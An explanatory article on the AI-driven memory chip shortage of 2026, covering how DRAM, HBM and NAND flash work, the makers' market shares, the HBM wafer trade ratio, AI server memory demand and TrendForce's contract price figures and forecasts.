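# The AI-driven memory chip shortage of 2026 and SK Hynix's forecast that it will last to 2030

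## Memory chips and how they became scarce by September 2026

In 2026 a global shortage of memory chips, which store data in electronic devices, raised the prices of laptops, phones, game consoles, cars and network equipment. The main cause was the construction of data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). These need very large amounts of memory, and the companies that build them can pay more for it than makers of phones or laptops can. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites estimates that data centres would take between 50% and 70% of all the memory chips made that year.

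Buyers and sellers disagree about how long the shortage will last. SK Hynix, a South Korean company and the world's second-largest memory maker, expects it to run to 2030 and repeated this with its quarterly results in October, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). Jason Chen, chief executive of the Taiwanese PC maker Acer, disputes such forecasts and thinks PC prices could start to fall by late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Acer CEO says PC prices could fall by 2027*. Neither company is neutral, because SK Hynix sells memory and Acer buys it.

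### What each kind of memory does

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the fast working memory of a computer, phone or server. When someone opens a document on a laptop, the laptop copies it from storage into DRAM, which the processor can read and write much faster. A DRAM cell stores one bit, a 0 or a 1, as charge on a tiny capacitor connected to a transistor. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to rewrite its cells continually and loses its contents when the power goes off. New laptops and servers mostly use a type called DDR5. Phones use LPDDR, which draws less power, and many older and industrial machines still use DDR4 or DDR3.

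High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM built as a stack of up to 16 chips on a base chip, joined by vertical wires that run through the silicon. The stack sits right beside an accelerator, a processor for AI work such as an Nvidia GPU. A stack of the newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections, compared with 64 for a PC memory module. An AI model consists of billions of numbers that have to travel from memory to the processor repeatedly while the model writes an answer, so an accelerator with slow memory would spend much of its time waiting for them. CSIS expects that a single Nvidia processor could carry 384 gigabytes of HBM by 2027; many laptops have 16 gigabytes of DRAM. DRAM other than HBM is usually called conventional DRAM.

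NAND flash is storage that keeps its contents without power, because its cells trap charge inside an insulator, where the charge stays for years. The solid-state drive (SSD) that holds a laptop's files and programs consists mainly of NAND flash. A cell can hold between one and four bits. Storing more bits per cell makes the chip cheaper for its capacity but wears it out sooner, so industrial and network equipment often uses single-bit (SLC) NAND, while SSDs use three or four bits per cell.

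NOR flash also keeps its contents without power, but a processor can read any byte of it directly and run a program straight from the chip. Manufacturers therefore use it for start-up code, the first instructions a device runs when switched on. A home Wi-Fi router, for example, has a small, usually cheap NOR chip and cannot start without it.

### The makers and their shares

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The market research firm TrendForce put DRAM revenue at $192.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, of which Samsung took 37.8%, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). CSIS puts the three companies' share of global supply at 95%, but the latest revenue figures, which give them a combined 87%, no longer support that.

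Most of the difference is due to CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), a partly state-owned company in the Chinese city of Hefei. Another research firm, Counterpoint Research, put CXMT's share of third-quarter DRAM revenue at 9%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24. Three Taiwanese companies, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, had about 3% between them. Though small, they matter because they concentrate on the older types of DRAM that the big three are abandoning.

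SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have practically the whole HBM market, and their shares shift quickly. SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58% in the first quarter of 2026 to 50% in the second, while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33%, according to the Counterpoint figures in The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). Micron had 18%. Counterpoint expects Samsung to take the lead in 2027 because customers have responded well to its HBM4.

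NAND flash has more makers. Besides the big three, there are Kioxia (formerly Toshiba's memory division), the American company SanDisk, and China's YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies). Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, ranks YMTC third by bits shipped, with 16%, but fifth by revenue, with 13%. YMTC sells little to data centres, where prices are highest. Estimates of SanDisk's third-quarter revenue share differ. Counterpoint Research's *Global NAND Market Share by Revenue, Q2 2025* (2026) gives it 11% in the second quarter, and Choi has it losing two points in the third, which would leave 9%. The TrendForce revenues in 박 (2026), *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점*, imply a third-quarter share of about 11%.

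The table shows shares of worldwide revenue. The DRAM column combines TrendForce's figures for the big three with Counterpoint's for CXMT. Micron's NAND share is calculated from TrendForce's revenue figures.

| Maker | Home country | DRAM, Q3 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 | NAND flash, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 37.8% | 33% | 28% |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 28.7% | 50% | 19% |
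| Micron | United States | 20.6% | 18% | about 14% |
| CXMT | China | 9% | – | – |
| Kioxia | Japan | – | – | 15% |
| YMTC | China | – | – | 13% |
| SanDisk | United States | – | – | 9–11% |

Some buyers cannot use the two Chinese companies. The Pentagon lists both as linked to China's military, and YMTC is also on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it. Apple has argued for limited use of Chinese memory in consumer devices. Carmakers also cannot change supplier quickly, according to CSIS, because they must test and approve each component over a long period before building it into a vehicle.

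### From wafer to device

A memory chip starts as a small area on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Over several months, machines in a fabrication plant deposit, pattern and etch layer after layer until the wafer carries hundreds of identical chips. The memory maker tests them, saws the wafer apart and seals the good chips in protective packages. HBM stacks then go to a specialised plant, which mounts them beside the accelerator. Phone makers solder LPDDR and NAND flash onto their own circuit boards. Chips for a PC or server must first be put on a module, the small plug-in board commonly called a "stick of RAM", or built into an SSD. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron do this themselves for their large customers. Independent module makers, such as Adata in Taiwan and Kingston in the United States, buy chips from the memory makers and turn them into modules and SSDs for shops, small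 PC builders and industrial firms.

Module makers such as Adata have no wafer plants, so in a shortage they depend on the same few suppliers as Acer does, although TechSpot counts Adata among the memory manufacturers. The largest buyers negotiate a contract price with the memory makers, usually for a month or a quarter, and many have signed long-term agreements that reserve volumes for a year or more. Buyers without a contract pay the spot price, which is the price for immediate delivery on the open market. When orders exceed supply, the memory makers ration their output, which the industry calls allocation, and small buyers without long-term agreements get the lowest priority.

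### From the glut of 2023 to September 2026

Three years before the shortage, the industry had far too much memory. In the first quarter of 2023 it held 31 weeks of inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* (2025), or enough to cover about seven months of sales. The makers cut production, and SK Hynix ended the year with an operating loss. NAND flash sold badly too. Its revenue for all of 2023 was less than the record $46 billion it brought in during the first quarter of 2026, according to Wccftech's *NAND Revenue Explodes 3.5x to a Record $46 Billion* (2026). Inventories were back to normal by 2024.

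By then AI companies were buying accelerators in large numbers, and every accelerator needed HBM. SK Hynix had invested in HBM when others in the industry thought little of it, and became Nvidia's main supplier. Its operating profit doubled in 2025 to a record 47 trillion won (about $31 billion), according to *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027* (Yang and Li, 2026). All three large makers moved production towards HBM, which left less capacity for conventional DRAM.

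AI servers also use growing amounts of conventional DRAM and NAND flash. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) describes servers moving from about one general-purpose processor for every four GPUs towards one for each, and those processors use DDR5 or LPDDR5. Demand for storage also grew as more of the computing went into running AI models for users rather than training them. SSDs for data centres and other businesses took 48% of all NAND bits in the second quarter of 2026 and left consumer supply short, according to Counterpoint Research's *server led essds hit 48 percent of nand shipments* (2026). The research firm IDC (2026) gives AI infrastructure as the primary cause of the shortage, and names high-density DRAM for GPU servers alongside HBM. PC makers in 2026 were therefore competing with data centres for wafers, and often for the same types of chip.

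Memory prices began to rise sharply in the second half of 2025. The third quarter still looked like an ordinary good quarter, with SK Hynix's DRAM revenue up 12.4% on seasonal price increases and higher shipments. In October OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for its Stargate data centres, which by some reports could need up to 40% of the world's DRAM output. The letters were not orders, but they gave other buyers reason to worry about how much supply would remain. By late November TrendForce (2025) expected contract prices for conventional DRAM, both old and new types, to rise by nearly half within the quarter, and TechInsights was describing a major shortage. In December Micron announced that it would give up Crucial, its consumer memory brand. TrendForce forecast through its price service, DRAMeXchange, that contract prices would almost double in the first quarter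 of 2026.

The makers' revenue then grew far faster than their output, and almost all of the growth came from higher prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments were up only about 4%. For NAND flash, Choi found that revenue rose around 400% on the year and bits shipped rose 14%.

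In September 2026 supply was still short, although prices were rising more slowly than in the spring. TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise 13–18% in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). North American cloud companies did much to keep prices rising by ordering more server modules on top of their multi-year agreements. Buyers with tighter budgets were switching to lower-capacity modules, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026). The same analysis found that CXMT was earning more from servers than from phones for the first time, so not all of the new Chinese output was going to the consumer devices that were short of memory.

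According to TechSpot, however, Acer's chief executive, Chen, said that month that supply of most types of RAM and SSD had already caught up with demand, and that only high-end parts, such as the fastest DDR5 modules, were still scarce. The slower price rises and the falling demand for NAND flash in phones and PCs partly fit this view, but the results of the smaller Taiwanese makers do not. If only the newest parts were scarce, the makers of older DRAM should have had an unremarkable third quarter, but Nanya's revenue rose by 59.9% and PSMC's revenue from its own DRAM by 74.2%, well ahead of any of the big three. Evertiq attributes this to the gaps that the largest suppliers leave as they move to more advanced production.

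## How AI servers reduce the supply left for other products

AI data centres leave less memory for other buyers in two ways. Memory makers produce HBM for them on wafers that could have yielded about three times as many bits of conventional DRAM. The data centres also buy a large share of the conventional DRAM and NAND flash that the makers still produce.

### Shared wafers and clean rooms

Memory makers process HBM and conventional DRAM in the same clean rooms, mostly on the same machines. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, told analysts in June 2025 that Micron made its HBM with an established DRAM process and could therefore switch capacity between HBM and its other products, according to *MU (2025 - Q3)* (2025), a transcript of the call. Kim Taewoo, an executive vice-president at Samsung, said in September 2026 that HBM and conventional DRAM draw on the same wafer capacity, so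 making more HBM leaves less for other products, as 卜 (2026) reported in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

The makers cannot quickly offset this by processing more wafers, because they have little spare clean-room space and new factories take years to build. They can still fit more bits on each wafer by shrinking the memory cells. Micron's newest process in mid-2025, for example, packed bits 30% more densely than the one before. But Mehrotra said in *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call* (June 2026) that each new process now adds fewer bits than in the past. Supply growth therefore depends more on extra wafers, which require more clean-room space.

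On the same call, Mehrotra said that suppliers were converting NAND flash clean rooms to DRAM production, which also slows growth in the supply of storage chips.

SK Hynix earns more from HBM than any other company, but Chey Tae-won, chairman of its parent company SK Group, warned in March 2026 that too much focus on HBM could worsen the shortage of conventional DRAM for phones and PCs, according to Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*. He attributed the memory shortage to a lack of wafers. Williams writes in *SK hynix warns memory shortage could last up to 2030* that memory makers shifted capacity towards HBM because it had become one of the industry's most profitable products.

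### The trade ratio

HBM chips are larger than conventional DRAM chips of the same capacity because they need extra room for the vertical wires that run through each chip in a stack and for the circuits for its very wide data connection. In its *Wafer Demand Forecast Summary Q3 2025 Update* (2025), TechInsights estimated that DRAM accounted for 16% of wafers processed across the chip industry and expected that share to reach nearly 21% by 2030, partly because HBM chips are larger.

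Stacking also wastes good silicon. If one chip or one joint in a stack fails, the maker may have to throw away the whole stack, including the chips that work. Makers keep the real odds secret, but if, for example, each chip had a 99% chance of surviving the stacking, a stack of 12 chips would work 89% of the time and a stack of 16 only 85%. Naji also notes in *Total Recall*, a paper for the investment bank William Blair, that HBM has lower yields, meaning a smaller share of the output is usable, and costs more to package.

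The trade ratio is the wafer area needed for one bit of HBM divided by the area needed for one bit of conventional DRAM. At a trade ratio of 3, a wafer of HBM gives a third as many usable bits as a wafer of DDR5.

Micron has been the most open of the three makers about its figures. In June 2025 Mehrotra gave a ratio of about 3 for HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and more than 3 for HBM4, which has a larger chip. Mehrotra expected the ratio to rise again for HBM4E, the next version, moving "from about 3 towards 4" over the three products. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) repeat the figure of 3 to 1 against DDR5 and say that it rises with each future generation. In May 2026 Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's operations, gave a figure of more than three times the wafer capacity per bit, according to Otto's *Micron* (2026).

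By mid-2026 the higher ratio was also affecting Micron's costs. Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* lists it as one of two reasons the company expected each bit of DRAM to cost more to make.

Estimates from outside the company fall in the same range. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) puts HBM at three to four times the wafer use of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce News' *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times used a factor of 4 for HBM and 1.7 for GDDR7, a fast type of DRAM for graphics cards. GDDR7 matters because some mid-range AI chips use graphics memory instead of HBM.

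The ratio rises with each generation, mainly because newer memory has to move data faster. HBM4 has twice as many data connections as HBM3E, and the extra wiring and circuits take up area on every chip in the stack. The industry's average ratio will therefore rise as customers switch to newer products, even if each product's ratio stays the same. Industry estimates put HBM4 and HBM4E at about 40% of Samsung's HBM shipments in 2026 and about 80% in 2027.

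### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the industry processes 100 wafers a month, all for conventional DRAM, and then moves 20 to HBM at a trade ratio of 3. The table shows output in units of the bits from one conventional DRAM wafer.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers for conventional DRAM | 100 | 80 | –20% |
| Wafers for HBM | 0 | 20 | – |
| Bits of conventional DRAM | 100 | 80 | –20% |
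| Bits of HBM | 0 | 6.7 | – |
| All bits | 100 | 86.7 | –13.3% |

The 20 wafers used to yield 20 units of conventional DRAM and now yield 20 ÷ 3 = 6.7 units of HBM. The industry's total output in bits falls by 13.3%, although its factories process as many wafers as before. Phone makers have no use for HBM, so the supply of DRAM available to them falls by the full 20%.

A higher trade ratio reduces the phone maker's supply only if memory makers move more wafers to HBM to compensate. If they still moved 20 wafers at a ratio of 4, they would produce 5 units of HBM instead of 6.7, and 80 wafers would remain for conventional DRAM. But AI companies order a certain amount of memory, not a certain number of wafers. To deliver the same 6.7 units at that ratio, the makers would have to move 26.7 wafers, and conventional output would fall by 26.7% instead of 20%.

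If HBM goes from 20% to 30% of DRAM wafers, conventional DRAM would go from 80% to 70%, losing one eighth of its wafers whatever the trade ratio. 卜 argues that the squeeze on conventional DRAM could be two or three times as large as the change in HBM's share, but this counts the trade ratio twice, because a share of wafers already includes it.

The example also leaves out growth. In December 2025 Micron expected the industry to ship around 20% more bits of DRAM in 2026, and by March it expected growth in the low twenties, according to MarketBeat (2026). In a growing industry, a move to HBM may cause conventional output to grow too slowly rather than fall.

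### Why running a model takes so much memory

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 70 billion of them. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, nearly nine times the DRAM in a 16-gigabyte laptop.

The processor has to read all of these weights for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model generates. Naji puts the speed of one HBM3E stack at 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes per second, and that of a DDR5 module at 50 to 100 gigabytes per second. Eight stacks could deliver the 140 gigabytes in about 15 milliseconds. Eight fast DDR5 modules would need 175 milliseconds, so a single user would get fewer than six tokens a second. AI companies therefore have good reason to pay for HBM, even though DDR5 would hold the same data on a third of the silicon.

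Each conversation needs memory of its own on top of the weights. For every token that it has read or written, the model keeps some intermediate results, called keys and values, so that it does not have to work them out again for each new token. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and for each token every layer keeps 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, one token takes

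2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or about a third of a megabyte. The first 2 in this product stands for the keys and the values, and the last for the two bytes.

This model accepts texts of up to about 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the cache for a text that long takes 42 gigabytes. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate cache. Ten users with texts of that length would need 420 gigabytes of cache, three times as much memory as the weights take.

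Developers have found ways to shrink the cache. Many newer models store it in compressed form, and operators can use one byte per number instead of two, so the same text may need only a fraction of the memory. But people have also started to use models for much longer tasks. TechInsights' *System Memory is No Longer an Afterthought in AI Server Design* (2026) describes models that take in millions of tokens at once and servers with thousands of simultaneous sessions. At the rate of Llama 3.1 70B, the cache for a million tokens would need 328 gigabytes. The largest custom AI chips of 2026 carry 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026).

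AI agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, add to the demand for memory. An agent that repairs a program may read dozens of files and keep a record of everything it has tried. One request from a user can also start several agents, each with its own cache.

While an agent waits for a program to finish, the server can copy the agent's cache from HBM to DDR5 or LPDDR, or to an SSD if the wait is long, and copy it back afterwards. This often uses fewer resources than processing the whole text again, but it turns a shortage of HBM space into demand for the kinds of memory that PCs and phones use. TechInsights concludes that DDR memory, once a secondary concern, is now one of the main constraints in designing servers that run models.

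Training a model takes more memory per copy than running it. With Adam, a common training method, the developer stores each weight along with a correction, a more precise copy and two running averages. This takes about 16 bytes per weight instead of two, or 1.1 terabytes for a model with 70 billion weights, before counting intermediate results. But a training run ends after weeks or months and frees its memory for the next one, while the memory needed to run models grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

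### Server memory and solid-state drives

In late 2025, cloud companies started to expand their ordinary data centres along with their AI servers, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). Until then they had mostly sought HBM, LPDDR5X and the largest server modules, but now they also ordered server modules of many other sizes. These modules, called RDIMMs, carry DDR5 chips much like those in a PC.

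AI agents add to the demand for conventional DRAM. When an agent searches a database or runs code, a general-purpose processor handles much of the computation, using conventional DRAM. Nvidia has designed one such processor, Vera, to run agents, and Otto reports that the company sees it as a major source of growth.

The preference for AI also limits the supply of ordinary servers. In April 2026, TrendForce cut its forecast for that year's growth in server shipments from nearly 20% to about 13% because suppliers of several components were prioritizing AI servers, according to DRAMeXchange's *Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (2026). A hospital or bank that wants to replace its servers may therefore have to wait.

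Server makers now want LPDDR as well, to save electricity. Micron says its LPDDR server modules use a third as much power as DDR modules. With Micron's 192-gigabyte modules, one rack of servers can hold more than 50 terabytes of LPDDR, as much as 4,000 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Supply is so tight that even Nvidia decided to halve the amount of LPDDR5X on its next Vera Rubin modules, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026).

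Data centres also need SSDs for training data, copies of models and caches that do not fit into DRAM. In December 2025, several hyperscalers were about to test Micron drives of 122 and 245 terabytes. The larger drive holds as much as 245 one-terabyte laptops. Micron's revenue from flash memory for data centres passed $1 billion in the quarter to November 2025, and two quarters later its data-centre SSDs alone brought in more than $5 billion.

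Much of that increase came from higher prices. 龙's *AI存储税* reports that TrendForce expected contract prices of SSDs for businesses to rise by 235% over 2026. But volumes were also large. According to Counterpoint, these drives took nearly half of all NAND bits in the second quarter.

### The shares of HBM and servers

The table compares the two effects using TrendForce's estimates. It combines the HBM figures TrendForce published in June 2026 with its August figure, relayed by 龙, for HBM and server modules together. The wafer shares are for the end of each year. The last row is calculated from the first two.

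| Share of world DRAM output | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, share of wafers | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM, share of bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| HBM and server modules, share of bits | – | 51% | – |
| Trade ratio implied by the HBM shares | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

In 2025, HBM used 18% of the wafers for 8% of the bits, and conventional DRAM used the other 82% for 92% of the bits. Dividing 18 ÷ 8 by 82 ÷ 92 gives a trade ratio of about 2.5, which is rough because TrendForce rounds its percentages. This is a little below Micron's figure, probably because Micron compares HBM with DDR5, while TrendForce's total includes older types such as DDR4, which fit fewer bits on a wafer. Micron has an interest in telling investors that supply will stay tight, so it helps that a research firm's figures give a similar ratio.

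Other estimates of HBM's wafer share agree fairly well. Samsung's Kim put it at about 20% in September 2026 and expected nearly 30% in 2027. Commercial Times estimated that AI would take almost 20% of DRAM supply in 2026, counting HBM and GDDR7 by the wafers they use. The growth rate of HBM output is less clear. DRAMeXchange earlier carried a TrendForce forecast that HBM consumption would rise by 70% in 2026, but if HBM's share of all bits rises from 8% to 9% and total output grows by 20%, HBM output grows by only about 35%. Even a generous allowance for rounding raises this to little more than 50%.

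HBM uses many wafers, but its growth in 2026 cannot explain the whole shortage. Without HBM, the wafers of late 2026 could yield about 28% more conventional DRAM, but most of that loss already existed in 2025. The share of wafers left for conventional DRAM fell only from 82% in 2025 to 78% in 2026, a reduction of 5%. With the 20% growth in total bits that Micron expected, the supply of conventional DRAM would still have risen by about 19%. With Counterpoint's much lower estimate, that third-quarter shipments rose about 4% from a year earlier, the supply would have risen by about 3%.

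Server demand for conventional DRAM explains most of the reduction in supply for other products. If HBM and server modules together take 51% of DRAM bits in 2026 and HBM takes 9%, server modules take about 42%, which is nearly half of all conventional DRAM. This figure overstates AI's share by including modules for servers that have nothing to do with AI, but it also leaves out the LPDDR in servers and the graphics memory on AI chips.

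Some estimates of data centres' share are higher, such as the 70% in Tom's Hardware's *Data centers will consume 70 percent of memory chips made in 2026*. These estimates refer to memory chips in general and may include NAND flash, so they are not directly comparable with TrendForce's figure of 51%, which is a share of DRAM only.

Cloud companies can buy so much memory because they are willing to spend a large share of their budgets on it. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and NAND flash will make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026.

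HBM should take more wafers from conventional DRAM in 2027. If its share of wafers rises from 22% to 30%, conventional DRAM will have about 10% fewer wafers than if the share stayed at 22%, twice the previous year's loss. TrendForce also expects the combined supply of HBM and server DRAM to grow by 27% in 2027. Since these products already take about half of all bits, total DRAM output would have to grow by roughly 14% to keep the supply for phones, PCs and other products from falling. According to 鲍 in *美光电话会*, Micron expects HBM demand to grow faster than conventional DRAM demand until 2028.

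Memory makers could also move wafers from HBM back to conventional DRAM. They have had some reason to do so since early 2026, when 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules began to earn more per wafer than HBM. But phone and PC makers might get little of the added supply, because the more profitable modules are for servers.

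## What counts as a shortage, and how far prices rose

A shortage exists when buyers willing to pay the going price cannot get the volume they ordered. In a tight market they can get it, but at a much higher price than before. Reports on the memory market often call both a shortage. But a phone maker that cannot get memory chips has to stop production, while one that pays twice as much for them can keep producing and raise its own prices.

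Suppose a phone maker orders a million memory chips a month, one for each phone, and their price doubles. There is a shortage if the supplier delivers only 700,000, but the market is merely tight if the whole million arrives. The phone maker may decide that it can sell only 700,000 phones at the higher price, and order that many chips. The supplier can then fill the order, so the shortage has ended, although nobody has produced any more memory and the phone maker still sells 300,000 fewer phones.

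In a simple market, the price of a scarce good rises until some buyers drop out and the rest can get all they want. Memory prices adjust more slowly, because contract prices stay fixed between negotiations and some long-term agreements limit how far they can rise. Chip makers also do not sell every chip to the highest bidder, because they will need their other customers when chips are plentiful again. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) describes suppliers dividing their output according to what they think each customer actually needs, while keeping a balance among their most important customers.

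### Signs of a shortage

| Sign | In a shortage | In a tight market |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Makers deliver only part of them, or stop quoting prices | Makers deliver them in full |
| Allocation | Makers set a quota for each customer | Customers decide how much to buy |
| Lead times | Grow longer, or makers give no delivery date | Stay close to normal |
| Buyers' inventory | Shrinks although buyers are trying to build it up | Holds steady or grows |
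| Spot and contract prices | Spot is far above contract, because buyers who have run out pay extra for immediate delivery | The two are close, or spot is lower |

None of these signs is conclusive. Buyers who expect to receive half of what they ask for may order twice what they need, so unfilled orders can exaggerate a shortage. Lead time, the wait between order and delivery, covers only the orders a maker has accepted. Large stocks may mean that memory is easy to get, or that a worried buyer is hoarding it.

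The clearest evidence of a real shortage comes from the months around the start of 2026. TrendForce's *NAND Flash Prices to Rise 5–10% in 4Q25* (2025) reports an early sign, which was that Micron paused its price quotations in September 2025 because of pricing and capacity problems. By February 2026, orders for NAND flash far exceeded what makers could produce. Stocks shrank even at the largest PC makers, which had secured allocations of DRAM.

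At the end of March, PC makers that had received too little of their allocation had to buy more memory at higher prices from memory makers or module makers, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). These companies faced a shortage at the contract price but could still get some memory by paying more.

### How contract, spot and retail prices form

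Memory makers and their large customers often don't agree on a quarter's contract prices until well into the quarter. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) reports, for example, that in talks with phone makers Samsung seemed to want one large increase, while SK Hynix's first quotations suggested smaller steps. TrendForce expected final prices in late May, almost two months into the quarter.

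There is no single contract price. TechInsights' *Memory Pricing Report April 2026* (2026) notes that prices vary considerably with the timing and structure of each contract. TrendForce's published ranges summarise many deals, so an individual buyer may pay much more or less.

Many long-term agreements fix the volume but let the price float. Some also include a prepayment or a minimum price, which helps the maker pay for new capacity, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). Others protect the buyer by restricting price increases. In July, DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reported that several American cloud companies had multi-year agreements of this kind. By December, price ceilings applied to nearly half of the DRAM customers bought, according to Evertiq.

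Spot prices can change daily, and a few urgent orders can move them because much less memory is sold on the spot market than under contracts. Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update*, for example, reported that in May 2026 buyers who needed DDR5 for urgent orders raised their bids. Read's *Memory Spot Price Update* reported that in June DRAM buyers were reluctant to accept higher quotes and DDR4 prices hardly moved.

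The retail price of a memory module covers the chips, which the module maker may have bought weeks or months earlier, as well as assembly and the margins of the module maker and the shop. It also depends on what people will pay for an upgrade they can usually postpone.

Because these markets have different buyers, their prices can move in opposite directions. TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2* reports that DDR5 kits (sets of modules, usually two) became cheaper in American and Chinese shops in March 2026, while TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by about 60% the next quarter. Home PC builders could delay their purchases, but cloud companies kept buying server modules at higher prices.

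Prices diverged again in July, when contract increases were slowing but spot prices for DDR5 kept climbing because AI and other servers absorbed the available supply (Han, 2026, *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*). By that month, second-hand 16-gigabyte DDR4 modules in Huaqiangbei, the electronics market in Shenzhen, had fallen more than 30% from their peak (Read, 2026, *China Memory Prices Show Early Signs of Easing*). Second-hand prices are a weak indicator of what factories can deliver, since high prices also encourage people to sell the memory in their old computers.

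### Contract prices from late 2025 to 2027

The table shows TrendForce's figures for quarter-on-quarter changes in contract prices. The first two DRAM figures are actual results, and all the other figures are forecasts. Evertiq (2026) reported the first result, and DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) reported the second. The forecasts for the third quarter of 2026 appeared in July in DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and those for the fourth in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). TrendForce presented its 2027 forecast in Seoul on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

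The third column shows the price of a hypothetical DRAM chip that cost $10 in the third quarter of 2025, assuming its price rose by the midpoint of each range.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | Price of the $10 chip | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% (result) | $14.80 | 5–10% |
| Q1 2026 | 93–98% (result) | $28.80 | 55–60% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | $46.30 | 70–75% |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | $53.50 | 10–15% |
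| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | $60.10 | 15–20% |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | $64.60 | – |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | $68.20 | – |

Simply adding up the five DRAM increases to the end of 2026 gives about 230%, or a little more than a tripling. But each increase applies to a price that has already risen, so the factors have to be multiplied:

1.475 × 1.955 × 1.605 × 1.155 × 1.125 = 6.0.

Conventional DRAM would therefore cost about six times as much at the end of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. The factor is 5.5 using the lower end of every range and 6.6 using the upper end.

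A small percentage increase also adds more dollars when the price is already high. The imaginary chip's price rose by less than $5 in the last quarter of 2025 and by nearly $7 in the last quarter of 2026, although TrendForce describes the later increases as moderate. The price would have to fall 83% to return to $10.

TrendForce expects prices to rise 0–5% a quarter in the second half of 2027. Its forecasts for the full year would leave prices 8–31% higher than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects smaller increases through the first quarter and stable prices from around the middle of the year, so memory would remain expensive in 2027 under either forecast.

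DRAMeXchange's average contract price for an 8-gigabit DDR4 PC chip reached $20 in May 2026, up 25% in a month and the highest since the series began in June 2016, according to *Memory Chip Prices Soar to Record High* (富, 2026). Eight gigabits make one gigabyte, so the chips alone for a 16-gigabyte module would have cost $320 at that price. By March, the memory in some cheap consumer devices already cost more than the devices sold for.

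### How far the forecasts were off

TrendForce's forecasts were much too low while prices were accelerating. It first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. On 29 October, a month into the quarter, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised this forecast to 18–23%, but prices rose by 45–50%. For the next quarter, TrendForce raised its forecast from 55–60% to 90–95%, which was close to the actual increase.

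The forecast that DRAM prices would rise 58–63% in the second quarter also seems about right. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*, DRAM revenue rose 59.5% that quarter while shipments grew only modestly, so most of the increase must have come from prices. This revenue includes HBM, whose contract prices fell in 2026, so conventional DRAM prices may have risen somewhat more than the average.

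Prices probably rose faster in the third quarter than TrendForce had forecast. It had expected prices for all DRAM, including HBM, to rise by 8–13%, but revenue grew by 24.5%. For price rises to have stayed within that range, shipments would have had to grow by at least 10%, and TrendForce had expected them to grow only modestly.

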